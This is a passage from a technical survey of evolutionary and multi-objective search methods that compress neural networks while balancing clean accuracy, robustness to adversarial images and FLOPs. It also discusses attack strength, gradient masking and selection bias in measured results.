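| M1 | The archive is empty, so M1 enters. | M1 |
| M2 | M2 has higher clean accuracy than M1 but lower adversarial accuracy, so both stay. | M1, M2 |
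| M3 | M1 is better on all three objectives, so the rule rejects M3. | M1, M2 |
| M4 | M4 is the least accurate model but needs the fewest FLOPs, so it enters. | M1, M2, M4 |
| M5 | M5 is more accurate than M4 and needs fewer FLOPs than M1 and M2, so it enters. | M1, M2, M4, M5 |
| M6 | M6 dominates M1 and M2, which leave. | M4, M5, M6 |

M1 is no longer in the archive at the end, but rejecting M3 because of it was still correct. M6 dominates M1 and M1 dominates M3, so M6 also dominates M3. For the same reason, the order in which models arrive does not affect the values in an unlimited archive, which always holds the best trade-offs among all models measured so far.

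### When the archive is full

An archive with a size limit has to discard undominated models, and the usual aim is to remove them from crowded parts of the front. One method removes the model with the smallest crowding distance. Another divides the range of each objective into equal parts, forming a grid of boxes, and removes a model from the fullest box. *Impact of diversity on bounded archives for multi-objective local search* (2026) illustrates the grid method with 20 models and eight divisions per objective. It warns that if the number of divisions is close to the size of the archive, each box may hold at most one model, so the grid no longer shows which parts of the front are crowded. Three objectives require even fewer divisions, because eight per objective give 512 boxes, while three give 27.

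Both methods can make an archive worse over time. Take an archive with room for three models that holds M4, M8 and M6:

1. M7 arrives. M8 has the smallest crowding distance, as calculated above, and leaves.
2. M9 arrives, with 80% clean accuracy, 45% adversarial accuracy and 0.20 GFLOPs. M7 now has a crowding distance of 1.66 and M9 has 2.15, so M7 leaves.

The archive now holds M4, M6 and M9. M8 needs the same number of FLOPs as M9 and is two points better on both clean and adversarial accuracy, but M9 was not rejected because M8 had already been removed from the archive. Li and colleagues describe this pattern and report that, on some test problems, most of NSGA-II's final population was worse than solutions it had found and discarded.

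A size-limited archive can avoid this decline by accepting a change only if it improves a score for the whole archive, such as its hypervolume, which measures how much of the objective space the archived models dominate. Removing the size limit is simpler. Li and colleagues note that an unlimited archive is often impractical because every new candidate has to be compared with everything in it, but in compression, comparing three numbers with a few thousand others usually takes far less time than building and testing a network. A search can store every configuration and its measurements, and keep the trained weights only for models that are still undominated.

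### MAP-Elites: the best model in each cell

MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, organises its archive differently. The designer chooses one score to maximise and one or more features by which models should differ, then divides the range of each feature into bands. Every combination of bands is a cell, which holds one model. As Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, explain, the algorithm fills some cells with random solutions and then repeats four steps:

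1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its model's configuration.
2. Alter the copy by mutation or crossover, and measure the new model.
3. Find the cell that matches the new model's features.
4. Store the model there if the cell is empty or the new model has a higher score than the current occupant.

The search compares each model only with others in the same cell, so the archive can keep a model that is dominated by one in another cell. Suppose the score is adversarial accuracy and the cells are three FLOPs bands, starting at 0.10, 0.19 and 0.28 GFLOPs. After the search has processed all six invented models, the archive holds M5, M6 and M1. It keeps M1, which M6 dominates, because M1 has the highest adversarial accuracy in the top band. It drops M4, the model with the fewest FLOPs, because M5 is in the same band and has higher adversarial accuracy.

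A dominated model can still be useful as a parent, because altering it may lead to a good model in a neighbouring cell. It is less useful to someone choosing a network, since a device that can run M1 can also run M6. *Tackling Neural Architecture Search With Quality Diversity Optimization* (Schneider, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2022) solves this with overlapping bands, each of which has an upper limit, such as the most a certain phone can handle, but no lower limit. In the example, M5 would then be the best model under 0.19 GFLOPs and M6 the best under 0.28. In the widest band, M6 only equals M1's adversarial accuracy, so M1 would keep its place unless ties went to the model with fewer FLOPs.

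Schneider and colleagues argue that this matches what engineers need, which is the best network for each of a few known devices and not the whole front. They tested MAP-Elites on Once-for-All, a trained supernet, with seven limits on running time from 15 to 33 milliseconds. They compared it with an evolutionary search run separately for each limit. MAP-Elites found networks with lower clean error at six of the seven limits, by 0.06 to 0.16 points, and was 0.03 points worse at the tightest. The gain from sharing one search is small but consistent, though the errors are predictions from a model of the supernet's accuracy.

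They also used a related method to prune MobileNetV2 on photographs of dog breeds. After testing 69 pruning configurations, it returned a network for each of three overlapping size bands:

| Band | Weights kept by the best network | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% of weights | 48% | 31.20% |
| 40–60% of weights | 55% | 29.07% |
| 40–70% of weights | 69% | 27.76% |
| Unpruned network | 100% | 20.25% |

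One search produced all three networks, but even the largest has an error 7.5 points above the unpruned network's.

No published method seems to use a MAP-Elites grid to compress networks for adversarial accuracy. Such a grid could use bands of FLOPs and clean accuracy as the features and adversarial accuracy as the score, so that each cell would hold the most robust network found within its bands. Measurement noise would be a problem because a cell keeps the model with the highest measured score, even if that score was lucky. Schneider and colleagues tested their methods only where repeated measurements give the same result.

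### What the published searches optimise

The four systems introduced at the start of this section all use NSGA-II, but they differ in their objectives.

| Method | Objectives | Models measured per run |
|---|---|---|
| EMOMC | Either high clean accuracy and low energy use, or high clean accuracy and small storage size | 10,000 |
| Two-phase pruning | Few non-zero weights and low clean error | About 2,500 in each phase |
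| MO-EvoPruneDeepTL | High clean accuracy, few active neurons and good detection of unfamiliar inputs | 200 |
| RoCo-NAS | Low clean error, few FLOPs and low error on a fixed set of adversarial images | About 800 |

Only RoCo-NAS includes all three of clean accuracy, resistance to attack and FLOPs.

#### EMOMC

EMOMC optimizes energy and storage in separate searches. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for not combining them with accuracy in one three-objective search. The combined search would have to consider hardware designs and storage formats together, which would greatly enlarge the space of choices. Testing is also slow enough to limit the population to fewer than 100 models, which would be spread thinly over a three-dimensional front.

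The method can measure 10,000 models because it does all the training beforehand. It prunes the original network at every level from 1% to 100% in steps of one point, fine-tunes each version, and saves the results in a library. This takes about 24 hours. The search then loads the version with the right sparsity, rounds each layer's weights to the chosen bit-width, and tests the result without further training. The search takes less than an hour on one graphics card.

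For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, EMOMC cut estimated energy use by a factor of 8.9 to 14.0, depending on the hardware design, and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. Two methods that only prune filters cut energy use by at most a factor of 2.5, with losses of 0.1 and 0.2 points. EMOMC has an advantage in this comparison because it also lowers the precision of the weights.

The starting network also affects the front. Before compression, MobileNet uses much less energy than VGG-16. But at accuracies below 88%, compressed VGG-16 networks used about half as much energy as compressed MobileNets on three of the four hardware designs. A search that starts from one network can therefore miss models that dominate the ones it finds, so it makes sense to combine the archives of searches that start from different networks.

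#### Two-phase pruning

An approximate front can also have gaps, where the designer has few models to choose from. Khan and Asilian Bidgoli's method aims to fill them. Its first phase searches for the two thresholds. The researchers then select a model on each side of a gap in the resulting front. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the larger model had 9.7 million weights and 92.98% clean accuracy, and the smaller had 6.3 million weights and 88.40%.

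The second phase starts from the larger model and gives each of its remaining weights a binary gene. To cover the gap evenly, the program divides the range between the two sizes into bins and creates the same number of starting masks for each bin. Weight $j$ in layer $i$ is deleted with probability

$$P = \lambda_i \left(1 - \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\max_k |w_{ik}|}\right),$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets how heavily to prune the layer. The largest weight in a layer always survives this step, and a weight close to zero disappears with a probability of about $\lambda_i$. Crossover and mutation then continue from these masks.

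For ResNet-50, the second phase found an average of 7.7 undominated models per run, of which about three stayed undominated after merging with the first front. Hypervolume rose from 0.807 to 0.862. Adding models to a front can never lower its hypervolume, so a fairer test would give the first phase as many extra evaluations as the second phase uses. The search compares models on only 500 CIFAR-10 images, so each image accounts for 0.2 points of accuracy, and some small differences between neighbouring models may be noise. The method also removes individual weights, which saves little time on most hardware.

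#### MO-EvoPruneDeepTL

Poyatos and colleagues use "robustness", their third objective, to mean how well the network can tell images like its training data from images of a different kind, such as pictures of leaves from a photograph of a coral reef. They do not use it to mean resistance to attack. The detector scores each image by the network's confidence in its top answer, after a rescaling that makes the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images clearer. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The detector can still score an attacked image as familiar, so a high AUROC does not guarantee high adversarial accuracy.

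The method starts with a ResNet-50 trained on a large dataset and freezes its convolutional layers, which turn each image into 2,048 numbers. The genes determine which of these numbers feed into a new layer of 512 units. Disconnecting all 2,048 would save about a million of the network's several billion MACs, so this kind of pruning barely changes the FLOPs.

Each run measures 200 configurations, and training and testing one takes between 1.7 and 8.5 minutes. Because 200 is tiny compared with $10^{616}$, separate runs can end up with different models. Poyatos and colleagues therefore run the search ten times, pool the ten fronts and apply the archive rule to the pool, keeping only the models that no other model dominates. The merged front comes from 2,000 evaluations, so a designer who runs the search once should expect a worse front.

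On photographs of leaves, a merged-front network that kept 10.8% of the weights in the new layers had 90.6% accuracy, compared with 93.5% without pruning. Deleting the smallest weights until the same share remained gave 63.7%. On synthetic images of hand gestures, however, deleting the smallest weights did better, with 94.3% against 89.4%. The algorithm also chooses among many models by their accuracy on the same test images used for the final score, which makes the results look better than they are, especially with test sets as small as 76 images.

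#### RoCo-NAS

RoCo-NAS minimises clean error, FLOPs and error on 9,791 adversarial images. Geraeinejad and colleagues made these images before the search began by attacking four standard networks (DenseNet, LeNet, ResNet and VGG-16). Some attacks changed a few pixels by any amount, and others changed every pixel slightly. Reusing the images avoids running an attack on every candidate, but images made against other networks are a much weaker test than a white-box attack on the candidate itself.

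The researchers compared RoCo-NAS with the same search run without the adversarial objective. From each final set they took the network with the fewest FLOPs. The RoCo-NAS network classified 82.15% of the prepared adversarial images correctly and had a clean accuracy of 95.80%, compared with 75.77% and 92.80% for the other network. But the networks from RoCo-NAS generally needed more FLOPs and had up to eight times as many weights.

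The extra size is probably due to the limits of the search. Ties aside, adding an objective does not remove any model from the Pareto front, so a complete search with three objectives would still find the small networks. RoCo-NAS had to cover a larger front with a population of 40, and it seems to have covered the low-computation end less well.

Geraeinejad and colleagues also compared two networks of similar cost, which is better evidence that the third objective helps:

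| Search | FLOPs | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adversarial objective | 34.22 million | 50.96% | 26.55% |
| RoCo-NAS | 32.22 million | 56.56% | 33.78% |

RoCo-NAS gains 5.6 and 7.2 points with slightly fewer FLOPs. However, this compares only one pair of networks, and the PGD attack described elsewhere in the paper is weak, with a budget of 1 (probably 1/255). None of the networks had adversarial training.

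A stronger search would train every candidate on attacked images and then attack it directly. RoCo-NAS trained each candidate for 25 epochs and took about 9.5 days on one graphics card. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps would take about eight times as long, or around 75 days. In ProARD, Mousavi and colleagues avoid most of this computation by running NSGA-II on predicted accuracies.

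## Evaluating thousands of compressed models cheaply

An evolutionary search spends almost all of its time evaluating candidates. Each candidate would need its own adversarial training, which takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, according to *TRNAS*, a paper on search methods that need less computation.

In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained every design in a set of 6,466 small networks, three times on each of three image datasets. (NAS is neural architecture search, the automated search for network designs.) This took about 107,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics card), or roughly 1.8 hours per training run. At that rate, a search that trains 2,000 candidates once each on one dataset would take one card five months, and larger networks would take longer.

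Some methods reduce computation by estimating each candidate's accuracy instead of measuring it. They may share weights among candidates, predict accuracy from a candidate's configuration, score networks before training them, or postpone adversarial training until the search is over. These estimates can be far from the true accuracy and still be useful if they rank the candidates correctly.

### Supernets trained on attacked images

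A supernet replaces thousands of training runs with one. In each round, the training program picks a subnet and updates only the weights that subnet uses. To evaluate a candidate, the search copies its weights from the supernet and attacks the resulting network without further training.

*Tiny adversarial multi-objective one-shot neural architecture search* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines a supernet with NSGA-II. Its method, TAM-NAS, searches among networks of about two million weights for those with low clean error, low adversarial error and few weights. Each network has 16 adjustable layers, and each layer uses one of 22 types of block and one of ten widths, which allows up to about $3 \times 10^{37}$ subnets. Some blocks contain only small convolutions, while the robust blocks add a non-local layer, which lets each position in the image use information from every other position.

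Supernet training lasts 1,000 epochs and switches to a new subnet every 20 epochs, so only 50 subnets are trained and each block type is chosen about twice in each layer. Only the block types vary for the first 500 epochs, because the supernet had trouble converging when widths varied from the start. To save time, most of the attack's gradient steps use only the network's first layer. An epoch takes 2.5 minutes on one graphics card, so training the supernet takes about 42 hours.

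NSGA-II then runs for 20 generations and evaluates about 1,000 subnets under PGD. Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure with different attacks during supernet training. The table gives results for the subnet with the highest adversarial accuracy from each front, after training from scratch on CIFAR-10. The last column is accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Attack during supernet training | Weights | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
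|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 8/255 | 1.75 million | 73.18% | 31.01% |
| 2 steps, 8/255 | 1.68 million | 76.54% | 31.83% |
| 10 steps, 6/255 | 1.68 million | 78.63% | 29.03% |
| 10 steps, 2/255 | 1.66 million | 81.95% | 8.82% |
| 1 step, 8/255, supernet twice as wide | 2.19 million | 79.87% | 31.73% |

Two attack steps gave a better subnet than ten on all three objectives, so a weaker and faster attack may be enough for the supernet. But Xie and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the 0.8-point gain in adversarial accuracy could be due to chance. The 8.82% in the fourth row is so low that the final training probably used the small budget too. If so, that result reflects the budget as well as the choice of design.

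Xie and colleagues also compared fine-tuning the weights that subnets on the front inherited from the supernet with training the same subnets from random weights. Training from scratch was better every time. With the two-step supernet, it raised clean accuracy by 17.1 points on average and adversarial accuracy at 8/255 by 9.0 points. They suggest that the supernet is useful for finding good designs but not for supplying good weights, perhaps because each sampled subnet trained for only 20 epochs. Training from scratch uses up much of the computation saved, since training ten subnets for 100 epochs each takes as many epochs as training the supernet did.

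The ten best subnets mostly use robust blocks in the first four layers and small convolutional blocks in the last eight. Their channels are widest in the first three layers. Xie and colleagues suspect that robust blocks near the input weaken the attack early. They built a network, Lego-Net, from the most common choice in each layer. It reached 80.50% clean and 35.02% adversarial accuracy with 2.15 million weights, which is better than the network in the table's last row on all three objectives.

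The number of weights understates how much computation this arrangement needs. Early layers apply each weight at many positions, and a non-local layer compares every pair of positions, which is 65,536 pairs on a 16×16 map but only 256 on a 4×4 map. A search that minimised FLOPs might therefore put the robust blocks elsewhere. The adversarial accuracy is also modest. HARP's ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity keeps about 0.11 million weights and reaches 45.50% under AutoAttack, a stronger test.

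According to the survey *HERCULES* (2026), the RobNet search adversarially fine-tunes each sampled subnet for a few epochs before attacking it. Another supernet search, REASON, uses the CLEVER score, which measures robustness without depending on any particular attack.

Once-for-All Adversarial Training (Haotao Wang and colleagues, 2020) also shares weights between different trade-offs. The network takes a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input. During training, the program draws $\lambda$ at random and minimises $(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{clean} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{adv}$, while small added layers use $\lambda$ to rescale the network's channels. An extended version also trains the network at several widths, so the user can set the balance of clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and FLOPs at run time, without a search or retraining.

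### Progressive distillation and a predictor

Sharing weights among many subnets can leave all of them poorly trained, because an update that helps one subnet may harm another. When Mousavi and colleagues trained their supernet on randomly chosen subnets, even the most accurate subnet was about 13 points less accurate than a separately trained ResNet-50.

ProARD, their method, therefore starts with the large subnets. It trains the largest one alone with TRADES for 300 epochs and uses it as the teacher for the others. The smaller subnets then join in three steps of 120 epochs each:

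1. Subnets differ only in width.
2. Subnets differ in width and depth.
3. Subnets differ in width, depth and expansion.

Each sampled subnet is a student $S$ that learns to match the teacher $T$. ProARD takes its loss from RSLAD, an earlier method that trains one student per run:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x), T(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta), T(x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are and is zero when they match. The attack looks for the change $\delta$ that maximizes the second term. The correct label does not appear in the loss. Compared with random sampling, the progressive order raised the best clean accuracy among the ResNet subnets by 13 points and the best adversarial accuracy by 14. For MobileNet-based subnets, the gains were 10 and 5 points.

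Attacking every candidate would still be slow, so ProARD trains a small fully connected network to predict clean and adversarial accuracy from a subnet's widths, depths and expansions. Mousavi and colleagues trained it on 2,000 sampled subnets, measuring adversarial accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. On 300 other subnets, the root mean squared error was 0.76 percentage points for clean accuracy and 0.72 for adversarial accuracy.

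Collecting the 2,000 measurements took 400 million gradient computations if each one used CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. That is as many as about 730 epochs of adversarial training with ten attack steps. Each gradient takes less computation on the smaller subnets, but the measurements may still take about as much as the 660 epochs of training. Once the measurements are collected, a prediction takes almost no time, so NSGA-II can run for 100 generations at each FLOPs limit.

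The table compares the chosen subnets with individually trained networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset and type of network | TRADES, separate training | RSLAD, separate distillation | ProARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 84.7 / 52.6 | 86.0 / 52.6 | 87.0 / 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 80.0 / 48.6 | 81.2 / 50.5 | 80.6 / 50.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 54.6 / 25.8 | 55.3 / 26.5 | 60.1 / 25.9 |
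| CIFAR-100, MobileNet | 53.4 / 27.2 | 54.9 / 28.7 | 55.3 / 27.8 |

ProARD beats separate distillation on both measures only for the CIFAR-10 ResNet. In the other three rows, each method is better on one measure. Matching separate training is a good result for subnets that needed no training of their own, although they have 6% to 25% more weights than the separately trained networks. Mousavi and colleagues report equal FLOPs. They tested these networks only with PGD and a one-step attack, so adversarial accuracy would probably be lower under AutoAttack.

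They also report that supplying networks for 50 devices takes 60 times fewer GPU-hours with ProARD than with RSLAD. With one RSLAD run per device, this would mean that all of ProARD takes less computation than a single RSLAD run. That is surprising for a method with 660 epochs of training, unless the count includes training a new large teacher for every RSLAD run. The saving grows with the number of devices, and someone who needs only one network may save nothing.

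### Scores that need no training

*TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates robustness from a network's untrained weights. Its R-Score combines the network's linear activation capability, which reflects how sensitive it is to small local changes in the input, with a measure of how consistent its internal features stay. A multi-objective selection rule then keeps candidates that are small and, according to the score, robust. Clean accuracy is not a separate objective.

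The search explores a space of about $10^{20}$ designs in 0.02 GPU-days, or half an hour. It keeps 50 parents and 50 children for 20 generations, so it scores about 1,000 new networks, at roughly 2.4 seconds each. The half hour excludes the final network's adversarial training, which lasts 120 epochs.

Over 20 repeated searches on CIFAR-10, *TRNAS* reports an average of 85.94% clean accuracy and 52.96% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, with standard deviations of 0.53 and 0.38 points, at 550 million FLOPs. The closest competing method is ZCPRob, a training-free score from *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025). Its best published network reaches 85.60% and 52.75% with 556 million FLOPs. The two methods are practically equal on these figures, although an average over 20 searches is a stricter test than a best result.

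R-Score favours convolutions over pooling layers, which increases the number of weights. Larger networks tend to resist attack better, so the score may partly reflect size. Ranking the same designs by their number of weights would show how much the score adds beyond size.

### Searching without adversarial training

*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) describes a search for designs that resist attack without adversarial training. The search gives each candidate 10 to 30 minutes of ordinary training and then attacks it. Each run measures 400 candidates, which takes at most 200 hours of training.

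The search has a single score,

$$F = \frac{17\,C A}{C + 16 A},$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under a one-step attack at 8/255. The best candidate had $C = 0.875$ and $A = 0.333$, which gives a score of 0.80. At that point, five more points of clean accuracy raise the score about 2.6 times as much as five more points of $A$. The score ignores computation.

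Valentim and colleagues chose the one-step attack because PGD would reduce the accuracy of nearly every network without adversarial training to about 0%, leaving the search no basis for choosing among them. They started the search from NSGA-Net, an existing design, so comparing NERO-Net with NSGA-Net shows what the search achieved. The figures below are shares of the whole CIFAR-10 test set, at a perturbation size of 8/255. They mostly report shares of the correctly classified images, which are higher. NERO-Net's accuracy under AutoAttack, for example, is 40.40% of the correctly classified images and 33.96% of the whole test set.

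| Training | Attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary | One step | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Ordinary | PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | None | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial | One step | 55.1% | 50.5% |
| Adversarial | PGD, 20 steps | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack | 40.0% | 34.0% |

The search improved accuracy by 6.8 points under the attack it used. After adversarial training, the order reversed under all three attacks. The evolved network has eight times as many weights as the design it came from (26.7 million compared with 3.4 million). Valentim and colleagues suggest that such a large network needs a different training recipe, but they have not tested one for adversarial training. Against l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, NERO-Net reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 52% for NSGA-Net.

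### How estimates misrank candidates

In TAM-NAS, the gap between inherited and retrained weights varies between subnets, so the search can reject a subnet that would have been better after retraining. For the two-step supernet, training from scratch gave between 0.3 and 16.3 points more adversarial accuracy than fine-tuning. If subnet A has 30% adversarial accuracy with inherited weights and gains 2 points from retraining, while subnet B has 27% and gains 12, B ends up 7 points ahead. But the search will already have rejected B if the two are equal on the other objectives. Xie and colleagues found that the order of the subnets on their fronts changed greatly after retraining. Retraining can correct the order only among the subnets that the search kept.

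This matters less for ProARD, because the device runs the subnet with the same inherited weights that the search measured. But the predictor adds its own errors. If these are independent and normally distributed, it ranks two subnets in the wrong order about 31% of the time when their true adversarial accuracies differ by half a point, and about 2.5% of the time when they differ by two points. The search also picks the highest predictions out of thousands, which favours subnets whose accuracy the predictor overestimates. Testing the final subnets under a real attack measures their accuracy correctly, but again does not recover the subnets that the search missed.

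Wu and colleagues trained 6,466 networks. Each design has six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations, such as a 3×3 convolution or no operation. An older dataset, *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), tested the same designs under attack after ordinary training. Wu and colleagues compared how the two datasets rank the designs on CIFAR-10 using the Spearman coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

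| Measurement after ordinary training | Agreement with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| Accuracy under a one-step attack | 0.937 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.382 |

PGD accuracy after ordinary training is a poor predictor, probably because nearly all the values are close to zero. Accuracy under the one-step attack is a much better predictor, which supports the choice in NERO-Net, but clean accuracy is better still and requires no attack. The coefficients cover every design, including many poor ones that any measurement would rank near the bottom. Wu and colleagues found that clean and adversarial rankings differ more among the best designs, which are the ones a search has to distinguish.

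Published search methods were also run on the dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen designs once adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Method | Information it uses | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the dataset | – | 79.4% | 48.2% |
| Local search | True PGD accuracy of 150 designs | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Local search | True clean accuracy of 150 designs | 79.6% | 47.8% |
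| Random search | True PGD accuracy of 150 designs | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| KNAS | Training-free score | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| NASI | Training-free score | 66.6% | 37.9% |
| AdvRush | Shared weights | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | Shared weights | 33.2% | 21.3% |

KNAS matches random search, which is a good result because random search looks up the results of 150 adversarial training runs that would take about 275 GPU-hours to do. *TRNAS* reports that its search found the best design in the dataset, using about 130 evaluations in the best case. ZCPRob reached 77.9% clean and 47.0% adversarial accuracy.

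DARTS and AdvRush, the two methods in the comparison that share weights, did far worse than random search. They train a mixture of all the operations at once, whereas TAM-NAS and ProARD train one sampled subnet at a time, so the result is a reason for caution about shared weights but not a direct test of TAM-NAS or ProARD.

The designs in the dataset differ only in their operations and connections, so the dataset can't be used to test how well an estimate ranks models that compression has given different channel counts, sparsities or bit-widths.

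## How attacks and cost measures change the results

A search that tests every candidate directly can still return the wrong Pareto front, because a weak attack overstates adversarial accuracy and a FLOPs count can poorly predict the time or energy a device needs.

### Attack strength

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 pruning methods, only nine of which had been tested with AutoAttack in their original papers. The other 17, some of which are older than AutoAttack, were tested mainly with PGD. Three of the 26 evaluations used fewer than ten attack steps. The papers that did use AutoAttack often ran it on a few networks and reported PGD results for the rest.

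Piras and colleagues compared the PGD figures in the original papers with their own AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, at the same sparsity or the nearest one available. The original figures were 1.70 to 6.37 points higher. Part of the difference may come from training, because Piras and colleagues pruned new networks instead of re-testing the old ones. The smallest gap compares a published network at 93.75% sparsity with a new one at 90%, so the gap at equal sparsity would probably be larger.

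If PGD overstated every model by the same amount, their order would not change. But the size of the error varies. These figures are for unstructured pruning of ResNet-18:

| Method | Sparsity | PGD, original paper | AutoAttack, re-test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| RobustBird | 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| TwinRep | 95% | 47.10% | 41.47% | 5.63 |
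| RobustBird | 95% | 47.53% | 44.60% | 2.93 |

At 90% sparsity, the order reverses, although both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. At 95% sparsity, RobustBird's lead grows from 0.4 to 3.1 points.

Errors of this size can change which models are on the front. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | GFLOPs | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 82% | 0.20 | 50.0% | 44.0% |
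| Q | 83% | 0.19 | 49.0% | 46.5% |
| R | 80% | 0.20 | 49.5% | 47.5% |

Under PGD, P dominates R, so the archive keeps P and Q and discards R. Under AutoAttack, Q dominates P, and R has the highest adversarial accuracy of the three, so the Pareto front is Q and R. Re-testing only the archived models with AutoAttack would show that Q dominates P, but it would not recover R, which is no longer in the archive.

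### Gradient masking

Some networks resist PGD without being more robust. This is gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes as the case where adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are not useful for finding them.

Rounding easily causes gradient masking. A tiny change to an activation usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A larger change may alter the rounded value, but the gradient doesn't reflect this. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that an attacker can get round the problem with a black-box attack, or by making adversarial images on a full-precision copy of the network and using them on the quantised one. Another common fix is to treat the rounding step as if its slope were 1 when computing gradients.

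Rounding the activations matters more than rounding the weights. The weights stay fixed during an attack, so the output of a network with rounded weights still changes smoothly with the image. The experiments in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) fit this explanation, showing signs of masking when the activations were rounded and no apparent robustness when only the weights were.

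Lin and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet-18 networks with 2-bit quantisation on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in the function applied to the activations before rounding.

| Activation function | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |
| Tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |

A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so a white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much. However, the tanh network's accuracy was 71.03% under the white-box attack and 61.57% under the black-box attack. The 71.03% therefore reflects a failed attack, and the network's true adversarial accuracy is at most 61.57% if both attacks had the same budget.

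A single check may not reveal that an attack is too weak to measure a network's robustness. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) found that binary networks, which use 1-bit values, kept more accuracy under PGD than full-precision networks, even with 20 random restarts. Varying the perturbation budget showed no sign of a problem, but varying the number of attack steps did, as did a black-box attack that reduced accuracy more than the white-box one.

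Milder rounding does not always mask gradients. *AERIAL* (2026) reports that an 8-bit network for classifying brain signals kept 22.57% accuracy under direct attack and 22.78% on adversarial inputs made on the full-precision version. If the 8-bit network's gradients had been misleading, the transferred inputs should have lowered accuracy clearly more than the direct attack did.

Gradient masking is a particular problem for a search that also chooses bit-widths. Coarser activations need fewer BitOPs and can make a network look more robust under PGD than it is, so the search may fill its archive with low-precision networks that only seem to dominate the others. AutoAttack is a better test, but only one of its four attacks works without gradients, so it makes sense to add an attack transferred from the full-precision network.

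### The budget can change the winner

Most papers report adversarial accuracy at one perturbation budget, but a robustness curve shows it at every budget. PGD and AutoAttack need a separate run for each point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run because it looks for the smallest change to each image that fools the network.

Suppose a network misclassifies one of five unaltered images, and the smallest changes that make it misclassify the other four are 3/255, 6/255, 10/255 and 14/255. Its accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% when an attack can change images by up to 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255.

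Piras and colleagues plotted robustness against perturbation budget for networks pruned with HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA on CIFAR-10. For each network, they tuned the attack's settings on 2,048 images and then attacked the remaining test images with the best settings. HARP was the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA was consistently the most robust at large budgets.

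Each curve starts at the network's clean accuracy, which helps explain HARP's early lead. FlyingBird's lead is harder to interpret. The usual training budget is also 8/255, so a method may do best at that budget partly because researchers train and compare networks using it.

The choice of budget therefore affects which models a search keeps. In the benchmark's ResNet-18 results, HARP has higher clean accuracy and higher adversarial accuracy at 8/255 than HYDRA for all three unstructured sparsities. A search that measured adversarial accuracy only at 8/255 would discard HYDRA's networks, even if they were the best choice against a stronger attacker. Adding a second budget as a fourth objective would keep them, but would also leave more models undominated. Searching at one budget and drawing curves only for the final models takes less computation.

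### Why a search overstates its best models

A test on a limited number of images is noisy. If a model's true adversarial accuracy is $a$, the standard error of a measurement on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With $a = 0.45$, that is 2.2 points on 500 images and 0.5 points on 10,000.

Measurement noise matters more when a search keeps the best of many measurements, because this introduces selection bias. Suppose that 1,000 models all have a true adversarial accuracy of 45% and that their measurement errors are independent. The highest error would be about 3.2 standard errors on average. The top-scoring model would therefore seem to have an accuracy of about 52% if tested on 500 images, or 46.6% if tested on 10,000, though it would be no better than the rest.

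Real candidates do differ, so part of a winner's lead is genuine. If true accuracies vary around 45% with a standard deviation $\tau$ and the measurement error is $\sigma$, the best guess for a model measured at $m$ is

$$45 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(m - 45).$$

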